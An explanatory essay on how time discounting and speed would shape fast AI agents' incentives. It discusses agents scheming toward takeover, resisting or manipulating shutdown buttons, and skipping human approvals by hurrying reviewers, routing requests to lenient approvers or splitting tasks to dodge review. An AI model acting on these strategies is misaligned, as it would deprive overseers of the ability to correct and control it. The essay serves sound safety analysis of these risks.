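# Would Impatience Make Fast AI Agents Safer or More Dangerous?

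## Fast minds, discounting and myopia

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions it chooses itself. Suppose an agent thinks a thousand times as fast as a person and must wait a day for a laboratory to test a sample. It can do as much thinking as a person does in about 2.7 years before the result arrives. A person who had to wait 2.7 years for every test result would plan differently from one who had to wait a day, and might often settle for a guess. People who write about AI safety disagree on whether a fast agent would behave the same way, and whether its impatience would protect people or endanger them.

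Following the disagreement requires distinguishing wall-clock time from subjective time. Wall-clock time is what an ordinary clock measures. Subjective time measures how much thinking an agent has done, for example in computation steps or in tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. Using the term does not assume that the agent is conscious. The speed factor, s, is the number of units of subjective time an agent goes through per unit of wall-clock time, with a human at 1. An agent with s = 1,000 goes through a thousand subjective days, or about 2.7 years, in one wall-clock day.

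Slow feedback is information, such as a laboratory result, that only a physical process or a human can supply and that more thinking cannot speed up. It matters most before an irreversible step. For example, an agent might be able to release a new compound today, even though a test due tomorrow could show that it is poisonous. The value of waiting is what the agent gains by holding off until then. A patient agent weighs that gain against one day's delay, but an agent that thinks about 1,000 times faster than a human and counts subjective time weighs it against 2.7 years.

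### From a subjective rate to a wall-clock rate

An agent's discount rate is how fast a result loses value to the agent as it is delayed. At 3% a year, a result one year off counts for about 3% less than the same result now, and each further year removes another 3% of the remaining value. The half-life of value is the delay after which a result is worth half as much to the agent, which is about 23 years at this rate. The horizon is the rough delay beyond which results hardly affect the agent's choices. It is conventionally set at one divided by the rate, or about 33 years at 3%. This cutoff is loose, since a result at the horizon still keeps 37% of its value, falling to 5% at three times that delay.

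Now let the agent discount at a rate r per *subjective* year. A result that lies T subjective years ahead then carries the weight

e^(−r × T)

In t wall-clock years, an agent with speed factor s goes through T = s × t subjective years. Putting that into the formula gives

e^(−r × s × t)

and this is exactly the weight that an agent would assign if it discounted at the rate s × r per wall-clock year. So a rate r per subjective year is a rate of s times r per wall-clock year, and the half-life shrinks from 0.693/r to 0.693/(s × r). At 3% per subjective year the results are as follows.

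| Speed factor | Half-life in wall-clock time | Weight of a result one day away | Weight of a result one year away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 years | 0.9999 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 2.3 years | 0.999 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 84 days | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 8.4 days | 0.92 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 10,000 | 20 hours | 0.44 | effectively zero |
| 1,000,000 | 12 minutes | effectively zero | effectively zero |

The formula assumes continuous compounding. Dividing by 1.03 once per subjective year makes little difference, giving a half-life of 23.4 years instead of 23.1. At s = 1,000, however, that division must be done a thousand times per wall-clock year. Dividing once by 31 (one plus 3,000%) would give a very different answer.

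At a speed factor of 1,000, the agent still values the laboratory result. The day's wait lasts 2.7 subjective years, which reduces the result's value by only 8% at a discount rate of 3% per subjective year. The agent gives almost no weight to next year, however. At a speed factor of a million, the day's wait lasts some 2,700 subjective years, and the result is worth almost nothing to the agent. Treating "fast" agents as one class can therefore mislead, because one agent may care about the outcome of a plan or test that another discounts almost entirely.

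The wall-clock horizon depends only on the product of speed and rate. A mind at human speed with a rate of 3,000% a year has the same horizon as the one in the fourth row, and an agent at s = 1,000 with a rate of 0.003% per subjective year has the same horizon as a person at 3%. An agent with a rate of zero is not impatient at any speed. Wall-clock myopia here means a horizon that is short in wall-clock time, however long it is in subjective time. For example, the agent in the last row has a horizon of 33 subjective years, most of a human career, which is about 17 minutes of wall-clock time. The camps disagree about whether a real fast agent would hold its rate fixed per subjective year, and the arithmetic can't settle that.

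### Discounting per step and per second

The same conversion is an everyday engineering problem in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error on a numerical reward. Programmers usually choose a discount factor g between 0 and 1 rather than a rate per year, and a reward k steps ahead gets the weight g^k. The horizon is about 1/(1 − g) steps, or d/(1 − g) seconds if each step lasts d seconds. A common choice, g = 0.99, gives a horizon of about 100 steps, which is 100 seconds with one-second steps but only 0.1 seconds with one-millisecond steps.

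Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, worked out what happens as an agent's time steps shrink. They distinguish algorithmic time, the number of steps, from physical time, and these correspond closely to subjective and wall-clock time. They observe that if the designer leaves g unchanged as the steps shrink, the agent becomes "increasingly short-sighted". Going from one-second to millisecond steps speeds the agent up a thousandfold and cuts its physical horizon to a thousandth of its length, as the formula s × r predicts.

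The usual remedy is to state the discount per second and raise it to the power of the step length in seconds. De Asis and Sutton (2024) point out in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* that a steep discount factor of 0.5 per second is only about 0.98 per step for a robot that takes a reading every 30 milliseconds. If steps shrink from one second to one millisecond, keeping a horizon of 100 seconds means raising the factor per step from 0.99 to about 0.99999, and the agent then looks 100,000 steps ahead. Tallec and his co-authors also multiply each reward by the step length, so that an agent with a thousand times as many steps does not collect a thousand times as much reward per second.

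In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a simulated rotating detonation engine, an experimental design in which detonation waves run around a ring-shaped combustion chamber. The controllers adjusted the fuel pressure at intervals of d, which ranged from 0.25 to 8 units of simulated time across set-ups. (In a laboratory-sized engine, one unit would be about 49 millionths of a second.) A fixed discount factor g would have given each set-up a different physical horizon, so they fixed the horizon at 10 units and set g = 1 − d/10, which gives 0.975 for the shortest interval and 0.2 for the longest. Training went better than with a fixed g. They chose 10 units to match the time the engine needs to replenish its fuel, so the horizon depended on the engine's physics rather than the controller's speed.

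But keeping the same horizon in physical time generally makes faster agents harder to train. At the shortest interval, the controller makes 40 decisions in a window that holds barely more than one at the longest, and the training procedure has to work out which of the 40 led to a good or bad result. Holme and colleagues eased the problem by moving the controller's frame of reference with the waves, so that it could act less often and still follow each wave. This method depends on the symmetry of a ring.

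The standard formula also makes a small error by giving full weight to the first reward after an action, although that reward arrives a full step later. If all steps are the same length, the error multiplies every total by the same constant and changes no decision. If step lengths vary, the first reward still gets full credit however long it takes to arrive. De Asis and Sutton propose discounting the first reward as well. They tested this on a simulated servo motor with typical steps of 40 to 120 milliseconds and a 1% chance of a gap of about a second. When both versions were well tuned, the corrected one never did worse and sometimes did much better. If the test result was the laboratory agent's next reward after it sent the sample, the uncorrected formula would ignore the day's wait entirely.

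Engineers don't always want physical time in the formula either. In *Novel RL Approach for Efficient Elevator Group Control Systems*, Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet (2025) simulated the six elevators of a fifteen-floor university building, with a controller that decides only when somebody presses a call button. They compared a discount per decision with a discount per tick of 0.1 second. During the day, two calls could fall within one tick of each other, while at night the gap could last hours, or tens of thousands of ticks. Over such a gap, the discount per tick removed almost all the value of what came next, and learning became unstable. The discount per decision produced better rewards and shorter waits for passengers. This is partly because little happens in the building during a long gap, so an elevator controller loses little by ignoring its length. But the discount per tick failed through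 a small version of the laboratory problem, because a fixed discount on every short tick leaves almost no value in anything that follows a long wait.

Short steps still cause difficulties after the horizon is corrected. Q-learning, one of the most common methods in the field, estimates the total discounted reward the agent would receive if it took each available action now and chose well afterwards. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. But if it can choose again a millisecond later, a bad action does almost no harm. Tallec and his co-authors prove that the difference between the value of an action and the value of the situation as a whole shrinks in proportion to the step length, and that in continuous time the estimates contain no information about which action is better.

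Suppose that holding the wrong action for a second reduces the total reward by 1%. Holding it for a millisecond then reduces the reward by about 0.001%. A neural network whose estimates are off by 0.1% can rank the one-second actions correctly, but not the millisecond ones. Exploration fails for a similar reason. The usual method is to take a random action now and then, but at a thousand steps a second the random actions average out. The size of the learning updates also has to shrink in proportion to the time step d. If it shrinks too slowly, the network's parameters can diverge within an arbitrarily short physical time, and if it shrinks too fast, they stay at their starting values.

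Tallec and colleagues avoid this by dividing the vanishing difference by the step length and training the network on the result, which stays finite. On five simulated control tasks, they compared their method with a standard relative of Q-learning whose horizon they had already corrected. With shorter steps, the standard method still got worse on two tasks that involved teaching a simulated body to run, and grew more erratic on a third, a swinging pendulum. Their method held up well on three of the five tasks and less clearly on the others. Because the horizon had been corrected, short-sightedness can't explain the standard method's failures. A fast agent can handle long stretches of time badly because it cannot tell which of its tiny actions make a difference, and an observer could easily mistake that for impatience. The proof covers methods that estimate the value of actions, so it is unclear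 how far the problem extends to others, such as the one that trained the detonation-engine controllers.

### Three meanings of myopia

Writers on AI use "myopia" for at least three different properties, and a higher speed factor does something different to each.

A steep discount lowers the weight of late results smoothly but never to zero, so a large enough reward can still outweigh the delay. For the agent with s = 1,000 and a rate of 3% per subjective year, a reward six months away keeps about three ten-millionths of its value. The agent would wait only if that reward were more than three million times as large as what it could get today. The discount gets steeper as the agent's speed increases.

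A hard cut-off date works differently. An agent might want a high bank balance at noon tomorrow and care about nothing after that. Money that arrives at 12:01 does not count, however large the sum. Before noon, the agent has no reason to hurry, since money that arrives at 11:59 serves the goal as well as money that arrives now. The date is fixed in clock time, so a faster agent has more subjective time to think before the cut-off. At s = 1,000, a cut-off one day away leaves 2.7 subjective years for planning.

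Myopic training rewards each action only for its near consequences, so the agent isn't trained to plan for distant ones. In the extreme case, the discount factor g is zero and only the immediate reward counts. The term "myopic" describes the training procedure, and what the resulting agent values need not match what the procedure rewarded. Speed matters here only through the length of a step, since a one-step horizon could be a second in one system and a week in another.

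### How fast present models are

Speed factors of a thousand or a million are suppositions. For existing systems, the nearest thing to a measurement is the rate at which language models produce text. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), dated August 13, reports up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 14 times its standard speed. A fast mode for the newer GPT-6 Astra followed in October and is up to eight times as fast as the standard mode, according to Harris (2026) in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares models from many companies, lists ordinary service for GPT-6 Astra at 50 to 67 tokens per second, depending on how much reasoning the user asks for. The fastest model listed, Celeris-1, produces 1,581.

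People speak at about 150 words a minute, or roughly three tokens a second. Relative to that, a model at 60 tokens per second has a speed factor of about 20, and one at 750 has a factor of about 250. If these models discounted at 3% per subjective year, the value they place on a future reward would halve with about 14 months of calendar delay for the first and about a month for the second, both far longer than 12 minutes.

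This yardstick is poor, however, because people think without speaking, and nobody knows how many tokens a second of silent thought is worth. The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* compares computation instead. It estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second and that the best models of its day needed 10^11 to 10^12 operations to produce one token. A brain's worth of computing power could therefore produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, and the essay concludes that language models do not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. By this measure, 750 tokens per second is a speed factor below one. The brain estimate is rough and models have changed since, but the two yardsticks are both defensible and differ by a factor of several hundred or more, so quoting a speed factor to two digits is unjustified.

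The amount of work a token represents also varies between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra used about 27,000 output tokens per task, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 for the same overall score. A model that produces tokens faster can still take longer to finish a task. Solar Pro 4 produces about three times as many tokens per second as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but in a later update of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, it took 63.5 minutes per task, compared with 37 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

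Models can be slow to react as well. *Ultra Instinct* (2025) put the delay before a typical model's first token at about half a second, which allows one or two exchanges per second, compared with five to ten in natural conversation between people. Models can also do some of their thinking in parallel. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) announced more than 1,000 tokens per second on a trillion-parameter model, and promoted the speed partly as a way to run dozens of parallel lines of reasoning in the same wall-clock time. Whether dozens of parallel minutes count as an hour of subjective time or only a minute depends on the definition. For a discount per step, the natural answer is a minute, because no single line of reasoning is any longer.

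Researchers at MIT's McGovern Institute, led by Evelina Fedorenko, found that the kinds of problems that require the most processing from reasoning models are also the kinds that take people longest. This is some evidence for using token counts to compare one task with another. However, it does not establish how many of a model's tokens correspond to one second of human thought, which is needed to calculate the speed factor.

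Faster models also shorten some waits, because feedback from software experiments can speed up along with the model. OpenAI describes research staff who used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, and who now expect to fit several rounds into a working day. But a cell culture takes as long as it did before, so waits of that kind make up a growing share of agents' subjective time as the agents get faster.

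People disagree about how a fast agent would respond to such waits. Some hope that an agent with a horizon of days or minutes would not pursue long plans against human interests, because the benefits would come too late to be worth the effort. Others fear that it would take drastic, irreversible steps rather than wait for slow feedback. A third group denies that a fast mind would be impatient at all, since it need not discount by subjective time.

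## The case that impatience would make fast agents safer

An agent that sets out to deceive its operators or seize power uses time and computing power on the scheme, behaves well when misbehaving would bring more immediate gains, and risks discovery, all for a reward that arrives only once people can no longer interfere. *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, an online essay, describes deceit as a trade in which the agent gives up utility (the quantity it tries to maximize) now and in the near future to get much more of it in the far future. An agent that barely values the far future has little reason to make that trade. The argument's main attraction is that it doesn't require the agent to care about people or respect their rules, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI will do either.

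Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive humans and thwart human control, and they propose a ban on building sufficiently capable ones. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines models that behave well in training to gain power later. Such a model must have goals that reach beyond the episode, the stretch of activity that training scores as a unit. A model that cares only about its reward within the episode gains nothing from a takeover after it ends, but if the episode is long enough, the model could still fake good behavior to gain power before the end.

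A fast agent that discounts by subjective time would have a short wall-clock horizon even if nobody designed it to. But taking over the world could be enormously valuable to the agent, so the argument needs an estimate of how short the horizon must be to outweigh that value.

### The hundred half-lives bound

*Limiting an AGI's Context Temporally*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous EulersApprentice, makes such an estimate for an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. With a ten-minute phone call, the AI could start a scheme that gives it control of the world half a year later. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10^27 grams, enough for roughly that many paperclips. Adding a couple of orders of magnitude for the benefit of working undisturbed brings the total to about 10^30 paperclips, which is close to 2^100. Each half-life of delay halves the present value of those paperclips,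 so if they are 100 half-lives away, they are worth about one paperclip now. An agent that has to give up a paperclip to start the scheme would reject any takeover that needs more than 100 half-lives.

The same reasoning works for any prize. Let R be the value of the prize divided by the value of what the agent gives up now, h the half-life and T the delay. The prize then outweighs the sacrifice only if R × 2^(−T/h) is greater than 1, which means that T must be less than

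h × log2(R)

The bound grows with the logarithm of the prize, so multiplying the prize by a thousand adds only ten half-lives. Even if the agent could use all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, roughly 10^56 grams, the bound would rise to just 186 half-lives. If a takeover has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the bound falls by 20 half-lives.

However, the bound exists only if the agent must give up something to make the phone call. If it gives up only a billionth of a paperclip, the bound rises by 30 half-lives. The bound also might not apply if the agent assigns some small probability to a vast payoff that involves no delay, such as sending paperclips back in time.

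Diminishing returns rule out some of these escapes and lower the bound. The bound is 100 half-lives if the agent values the last paperclip as much as the first. If it values the square root of the number of paperclips, a prize of 10^30 paperclips is worth 10^15 times as much as one, and the bound falls to 50 half-lives. If each doubling adds one unit of value, the prize is worth about 100 times as much as a single paperclip, and the bound is 6.6 half-lives. The table gives the longest takeover that would be worthwhile at a discount rate of 3% per subjective year.

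| Speed factor | Every paperclip counts equally | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,300 years | 1,150 years | 153 years |
| 100 | 23 years | 12 years | 18 months |
| 1,000 | 2.3 years | 14 months | 56 days |
| 10,000 | 84 days | 42 days | 5.6 days |
| 1,000,000 | 20 hours | 10 hours | 81 minutes |

If every paperclip counts equally, an agent would need a speed factor above about 4,600 to turn down the half-year scheme. A model 250 times as fast as human speech would still accept a nine-year takeover. So impatience protects people only from agents that are much faster than present models or discount far more steeply than 3%, and only if no takeover can be completed in the time those agents would accept.

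EulersApprentice intended the short half-life for prototypes and would lengthen it as confidence in the AI grew. One reader objected that such an AI might throw a brick at somebody just because it wanted to, without caring where the brick would be in two seconds. EulersApprentice accepted that outcome as better than having an AI patient enough to take over the world, since people could learn from the attack what was wrong with the AI's goals and how to start fixing them.

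### Getting an impatient agent to reveal itself

Steep discounting could also make safety tests more informative. *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas*, whose author disclaims expertise in the field, imagines testers giving a paperclip-making AI an opportunity to steal resources and make 10 extra paperclips. If the AI declines, the testers learn little, because their precautions may have worked or the AI may be earning their trust so that it can turn the Earth into 6 × 10^27 paperclips next week.

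Now suppose that the AI discounts at 35% per hour, so that a paperclip an hour from now is worth 0.65 of a paperclip today. A week has 168 hours, and the prize is worth

6 × 10^27 × 0.65^168 ≈ 0.0002

Ten paperclips now are worth 10, about 45,000 times as much. The AI therefore steals the resources and reveals its misalignment while the testers can still turn it off.

At a discount rate of 35% per hour, the value of a future prize halves about every 97 minutes. A prize of 6 × 10^27 then justifies a sacrifice of 10 only if it arrives within 89 half-lives, or just under six days, so an AI that could take over in five days would still hide its intentions. The proposed remedy is a higher discount rate. To deter a takeover that took one day, the half-life would have to be under about 16 minutes. An agent that discounts at 3% per subjective year reaches 35% per hour only at a speed factor of about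 126,000. At a speed factor of 1,000, a week's wait removes only 44% of the prize's value, so the agent would behave well while it waited.

Diminishing returns make the test much stronger. In the second version, the first paperclip is worth 1, the next 0.5, the next 0.25 and so on. Ten paperclips are worth 1.998, and no number of paperclips is worth more than 2. Suppose the testers offer the AI either ten paperclips now or a guaranteed chance to convert the whole universe one minute later. The second option is worth 2 × 0.65^(1/60), or 1.986, so the AI takes the ten paperclips. It would make the same choice for any delay longer than about eight seconds.

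*Scheming AIs* describes a similar idea, an "honest test" for models that care only about reward within an episode. The test puts the model in an episode where bad behavior really will earn more reward, and gives it good evidence of this. Since the model has nothing to gain later from hiding, its best strategy is to misbehave openly. The testers don't have to stage a fake opportunity to escape, which an advanced model might recognize. They do have to convince the model that they are telling the truth, which could be hard if they have deceived it elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues think testing is unlikely to uncover dangerous tendencies in sufficiently capable long-term planners. An agent with a short horizon would be easier to test because it has no reason to save its misbehavior for later.

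The test works only if the AI really has the discount rate its designers intended, and *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* names a mismatch as the main risk. An AI with a hidden, patient goal would decline the ten paperclips and look safe. If designers later lengthen the half-life beyond the time the quickest available takeover would need, the AI could again behave well to earn trust.

### An oracle with a cut-off date

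*Can time preferences make AI safe?* proposes a hard cut-off instead of a discount, so that no reward, however large, has any value if it arrives late. Its example is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, with a utility function that drops to zero on a set date and stays there. However intelligent the oracle is, it has no reason to attempt a manipulation that benefits it only after that date.

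The essay distinguishes the time an AI needs to think of a deception from the time until the AI benefits from it. If the cut-off falls after the oracle has thought of a scheme but before it can benefit, the oracle might describe the scheme to its operators. It would do so only if this earned it utility before the cut-off, since being unable to use the scheme doesn't in itself give it a reason to reveal it. The author suggests that such an oracle could even help monitor other AIs.

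Speed shortens an oracle's thinking but not the physical steps that follow. A fast oracle would probably find any scheme long before the cut-off, but the scheme would still need wall-clock time to work. The cut-off protects people only if it comes before that time has passed.

The oracle also needs to know the date, and being able to tamper with its clock would defeat the design. The essay therefore suggests special hardware that measures time by a physical process nobody can alter, perhaps radioactive decay. The oracle's horizon should also be a fixed date. A contributor to the discussion of *Against discount rates* points out that an agent whose horizon always lies a set number of years ahead would want to replace it with a fixed date, that many years from the moment of the change.

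### Governing steep discounters through trade

An older suggestion, from an online exchange about discount rates, is that people could control steep discounters through trade. Patient agents save and invest, and the most patient eventually own almost everything. But as a rule, an agent saves only if the return exceeds its discount rate. At a speed factor of 100 and a discount rate of 3% per subjective year, it would need a return above 300% per calendar year. An agent that can't find such an investment spends what it earns and comes back to trade again, so the people who supply what it wants keep their bargaining power.

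The proposal was to give machines wants that only people can satisfy, even something as simple as praise, and to have them steeply discount future satisfaction of those wants. Otherwise a machine might displease people now as part of a long plan to secure more praise later. The proposal made an exception for human welfare, which a machine should discount at the same rate people do, because a machine that valued people's present welfare but not their future welfare could credibly threaten them with a terrible future.

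The other participant in the exchange replied that power matters more than discount rates, since a machine strong enough to get its way has no need to bargain, and that designers should instead give it the right goals from the start. This points to a serious weakness in the case for impatience. Trade gives people influence only while taking what it wants would be slower or otherwise worse for the agent than buying it, and a steep discount rate does not make theft any slower.

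### Patience and resistance to shutdown

An agent that expects to achieve more by running than by stopping has a reason to keep people from turning it off. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) is about designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thornley's Third Theorem shows that patience weakens something that might deter an agent from tampering with the button, namely the time and resources that tampering takes.

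The theorem compares possible histories of an agent, each a series of time steps with a number for how far the agent achieves its goals at each step. It assumes the following about the agent's preferences:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
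- It can compare any two options, so that it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- It is indifferent between histories with the same achievement at every step and the same moment of shutdown.
- It is patient in at least some cases. It would give up an amount e at an early step to gain some multiple of e at a later one, and would refuse an extra e early if that cost it some multiple of e later.

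For the proof, take a history in which the agent keeps running, and a copy that shutdown cuts off just before the later step. Suppose the agent likes running at least as much as being shut down. Because it is patient, it prefers a version of the running history with e less early and a larger gain later, so it also prefers that version to shutdown. It would therefore give up e to keep running. Now suppose it prefers shutdown. Because it is patient, it prefers the original running history to a version with an extra e early and a larger loss later, so it also prefers shutdown to that version. It would therefore forgo e to be shut down. In both cases, the agent would give up e to control the shutdown button.

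Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. Suppose it prefers finding no facts at the first step and 101 at the second to finding 50 at the first and none at the second. Suppose also that it is indifferent to getting an extra step before shutdown if it would discover nothing in that step. Then it would give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown at the next step, when it could find 101. An agent with a discount factor g per step would give up at most g × 101 facts, which is about 100 when g is 0.99 but only about 10 when g is 0.1.

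So the theorem does not rule out impatience as a partial solution. Thornley considers training impatient agents promising, but notes that even a minimally patient agent will sometimes give up something to manipulate the shutdown button. Impatience would prevent manipulation only if people could make manipulating the button require a greater sacrifice than the agent would accept.

For an agent that earns reward at a steady rate, the value of running forever equals the reward from one horizon's worth of work, so the agent would give up at most that much to avoid a permanent shutdown now. At a discount rate of 3% per subjective year, this is 33 years of work for an agent at human speed, 12 days at a speed factor of 1,000 and about 17 minutes at a million. The fastest agent would give up practically nothing today to disable a button that someone will press tomorrow, but it would give up as much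 as 17 minutes of work to stop someone from pressing it now. Thornley's time steps follow the agent's own actions, so an agent that acts many times a second can be very patient from one step to the next and still have a short wall-clock horizon.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an agent would seize control to avoid shutdown. The agent earns one unit of reward per step, and at each step there is a probability p that people shut it down for good. It can instead seize control, which costs it that step's reward and perhaps something more, and then run forever. Even if there is no further cost, this pays only when the discount factor exceeds

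(1 − √p) / (1 − p)

At a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the threshold discount factor is about 0.91, which corresponds to a horizon of 11 steps. If each step is a day, an agent that discounts at 3% per subjective year falls below the threshold at speed factors above roughly 1,200. At the same risk, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would give up to 49 steps' reward to seize control. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 never gains by seizing control, however likely shutdown is.

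The model overstates the appeal of takeover by assuming that it always succeeds, but may also understate that appeal by assuming that the agent earns no more per step afterwards than before. If takeover brought a prize of 10^30 one step later, almost any agent would want to take control. Saklakov's threshold therefore applies to agents that want only to keep running, and the bound of a hundred half-lives applies to agents that also want the prize.

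A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, reviewed in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), also depends on patience. They argue that a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation would probably avoid shutdown, because most of the reward functions that fit its training favor states it can keep returning to. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future only slightly, so it doesn't apply to agents that discount steeply. Thorstad rejects the result for patient agents too, because it assumes that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad also argues that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and that an agent that cares about human preferences would act on that evidence. If Thorstad is right, impatience would address a smaller problem than its supporters think.

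### The cost in usefulness

A heavy discount also makes an agent less useful. Thornley expects an agent that cares only about its next step to be of little use, and thinks it would seem to people to be "flailing wildly". Saklakov notes that a short-sighted agent might be poor at long tasks. *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* raises a deeper worry, that such an agent might never become very intelligent. If thinking about its programmers or improving its own reasoning brings no immediate reward, it may just make paperclips slightly faster, and people would then learn nothing from the test about the intelligent AI they worry about.

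The economics paper *Myopia and Discounting* finds a different link between intelligence and patience. In its model, people seem to discount the future because they can't foresee it clearly, and better forecasters seem to discount less. But an agent that truly values later results less would still do so however well it could predict them.

The worry that impatience would make an agent less intelligent is weaker for fast agents. An agent that thinks at human speed and discounts rewards by 35% per hour values a reward half as much if it comes 97 minutes later, so it would hardly bother to learn. For an agent that thinks a million times faster and discounts by 3% per subjective year, a reward loses half its value in only 12 minutes of clock time, but the agent experiences those minutes as 23 years. It would study a problem for ten subjective years, a little over five minutes on the clock, if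 this raised the eventual reward by more than 35%. It could be highly intelligent and do excellent work in mathematics or programming, but it would do badly at anything that depends on slow feedback, such as a six-month drug trial.

An impatient AI could still help with a long-term project if a person judged each step. *Scheming AIs* gives the example of someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. The AI proposes one step at a time and cares only about the reward for its latest proposal. If the person can recognize a good step, the AI's best strategy is to propose steps that lead to the billion. The arrangement fails if the person can't tell good steps from bad ones, or if the AI can seize control of the reward. Carlsmith thinks much AI safety research would suit such an AI, because it consists of short experiments, code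 checks and papers that people can review as they go.

Other ways of preventing resistance to shutdown also make agents less useful. Thornley (2025) pursues agents that have no preference about when they shut down. Thorstad describes a game in which agents trained along these lines collect coins. The game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, while the trained agent chooses between the two lengths at random, however many coins the longer game offers. An impatient agent would press the button if the extra coins came soon enough, so at a high speed factor it would lose little usefulness on quick tasks but a great deal on slow ones. Many valuable tasks are slow, and Carlsmith expects that people may well train AIs with long-term goals even if short-sighted ones could do the necessary safety research.

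## The case that impatience would make fast agents more dangerous

An agent too impatient to work toward a takeover that would benefit it next year also has little reason to avoid actions that would cause a disaster next year. Impatience could make a fast agent dangerous by leading it to ignore delayed harm, skip slow checks, take great risks to get faster tools, and disregard promises and threats that people would carry out only later.

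### Harm beyond the horizon

In the starkest example, from a reader's comment on *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas*, an AI with an extreme discount rate carries out a plan that makes a few paperclips immediately and destroys the universe tomorrow.

The essay's discount rate of 35% per hour supports the reader's argument. Suppose the AI runs a factory that will make a thousand paperclips an hour forever. To the AI, everything the factory makes from tomorrow onward is worth about 0.09 of a paperclip today. Taking over the Earth next week would add almost nothing to that value. Unless the AI could take over sooner, it would accept the end of the world tomorrow in exchange for one extra paperclip now.

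An agent that cares about people could make similar choices. For example, an agent might value every human life equally but discount future deaths at 3% per subjective year. There are about 8 billion people, or roughly 2^33, so after a delay long enough to halve the weight of a death 33 times, the death of everyone counts for about as much as one death today. The table shows how long that delay is in wall-clock time.

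| Speed factor | Delay after which everyone's death counts for less than one death today |
|---|---|
| 1 | 760 years |
| 100 | 7.6 years |
| 1,000 | 9 months |
| 10,000 | 28 days |
| 1,000,000 | 6.7 hours |

At a speed factor of 1,000, the paperclip maximizer's limit was 2.3 years. That is longer than this agent's limit because the maximizer expects to gain 10^30 paperclips, while this agent counts only the 8 billion people now alive. Impatience can therefore remove one agent's concern for living people well before it removes another's interest in taking over the world.

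Late harm may also take no extra effort, unlike a takeover. An agent gives up nothing by releasing a compound without checking whether it causes cancer ten years later. Steep discounting encourages such a release, even though it discourages a takeover.

The late harm could come from another AI. A second reader pointed out that if an AI with an extreme discount rate writes the code for new AIs, it has no reason to give them the same rate, as long as they do what it needs in their first five minutes. People who had built only an impatient AI might then have to deal with one that plans far ahead.

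None of this makes the agents hostile. They do not seek to cause later harm, and they are dangerous only if a harmful plan brings some benefit now. But people discount the future much less steeply than these agents would, so the agents would accept many bargains that people would regret. A third reader expected developers to remove the extreme discounting for this reason before putting such an AI to real use.

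### Skipped tests and approvals

Speeding up an agent does not speed up cell cultures, review committees or people answering their messages, so an impatient agent is tempted to go ahead without them. The temptation comes from this difference in speed. Sandberg (2018), who examines how faster computation affects human values and society, observes that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change.

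A delayed task's result loses value during the wait, even though the agent can often work on something else in the meantime.

An impatient agent would probably drop some checks before others, and it has the least reason to respect those that exist only to protect people. It may need the result of a laboratory test, such as whether a compound works, so it might wait for a quick test. It might also replace a slow test with a quicker, less reliable one, such as a simulation instead of an animal trial. But a person's approval often gives the agent no information about how to reach its goal. The main reason to wait for approval is that people will object if the agent doesn't, and their objections may come too late to matter to it.

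If developers build a system so that the agent cannot act without approval, the agent can finish the task quickly only by hurrying the reviewer or getting around the review. It could send its requests to whoever approves them fastest, or split the task into steps too small to need approval. It could also drop the task and do something quicker, so any model that compares waiting with acting has to include that option.

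An impatient agent would be more likely than a patient schemer to skip a check openly, and people could then catch it. How much that helps depends on what the agent did before then. If it deleted a file that has a backup, people can restore the file and correct the agent, but catching it after it has released a poison does not undo the damage.

### Tools that act at the agent's own speed

A fast agent could try to replace slow machinery instead of putting up with it. Yudkowsky (2008) makes this argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, using a human-like mind that runs a million times faster than a brain and experiences a subjective year every 31 seconds. He calls it a failure of imagination to assume that such a mind could do little harm because its machines and the people who follow its orders are slow, since no law of nature makes machines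 slow. Molecules interact within trillionths of a second or less, and Eric Drexler, who studies molecular engineering, found that molecular manipulators could complete more than a million mechanical operations per second.

Yudkowsky then asks what people would do in the AI's position, with human civilization locked in a box and able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that moved a few thousandths of a millimeter per second. They would put all their creativity into finding the shortest way to build faster arms. Yudkowsky concludes that a fast AI would aim for "rapid infrastructure", a way to manipulate the world quickly and on a large scale, and he expects this to be molecular nanotechnology. As an invented example, he describes a route that takes about a week from the moment the AI can solve the protein folding problem. Once the AI had the infrastructure, events would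 move at its pace, and people would have no time to respond.

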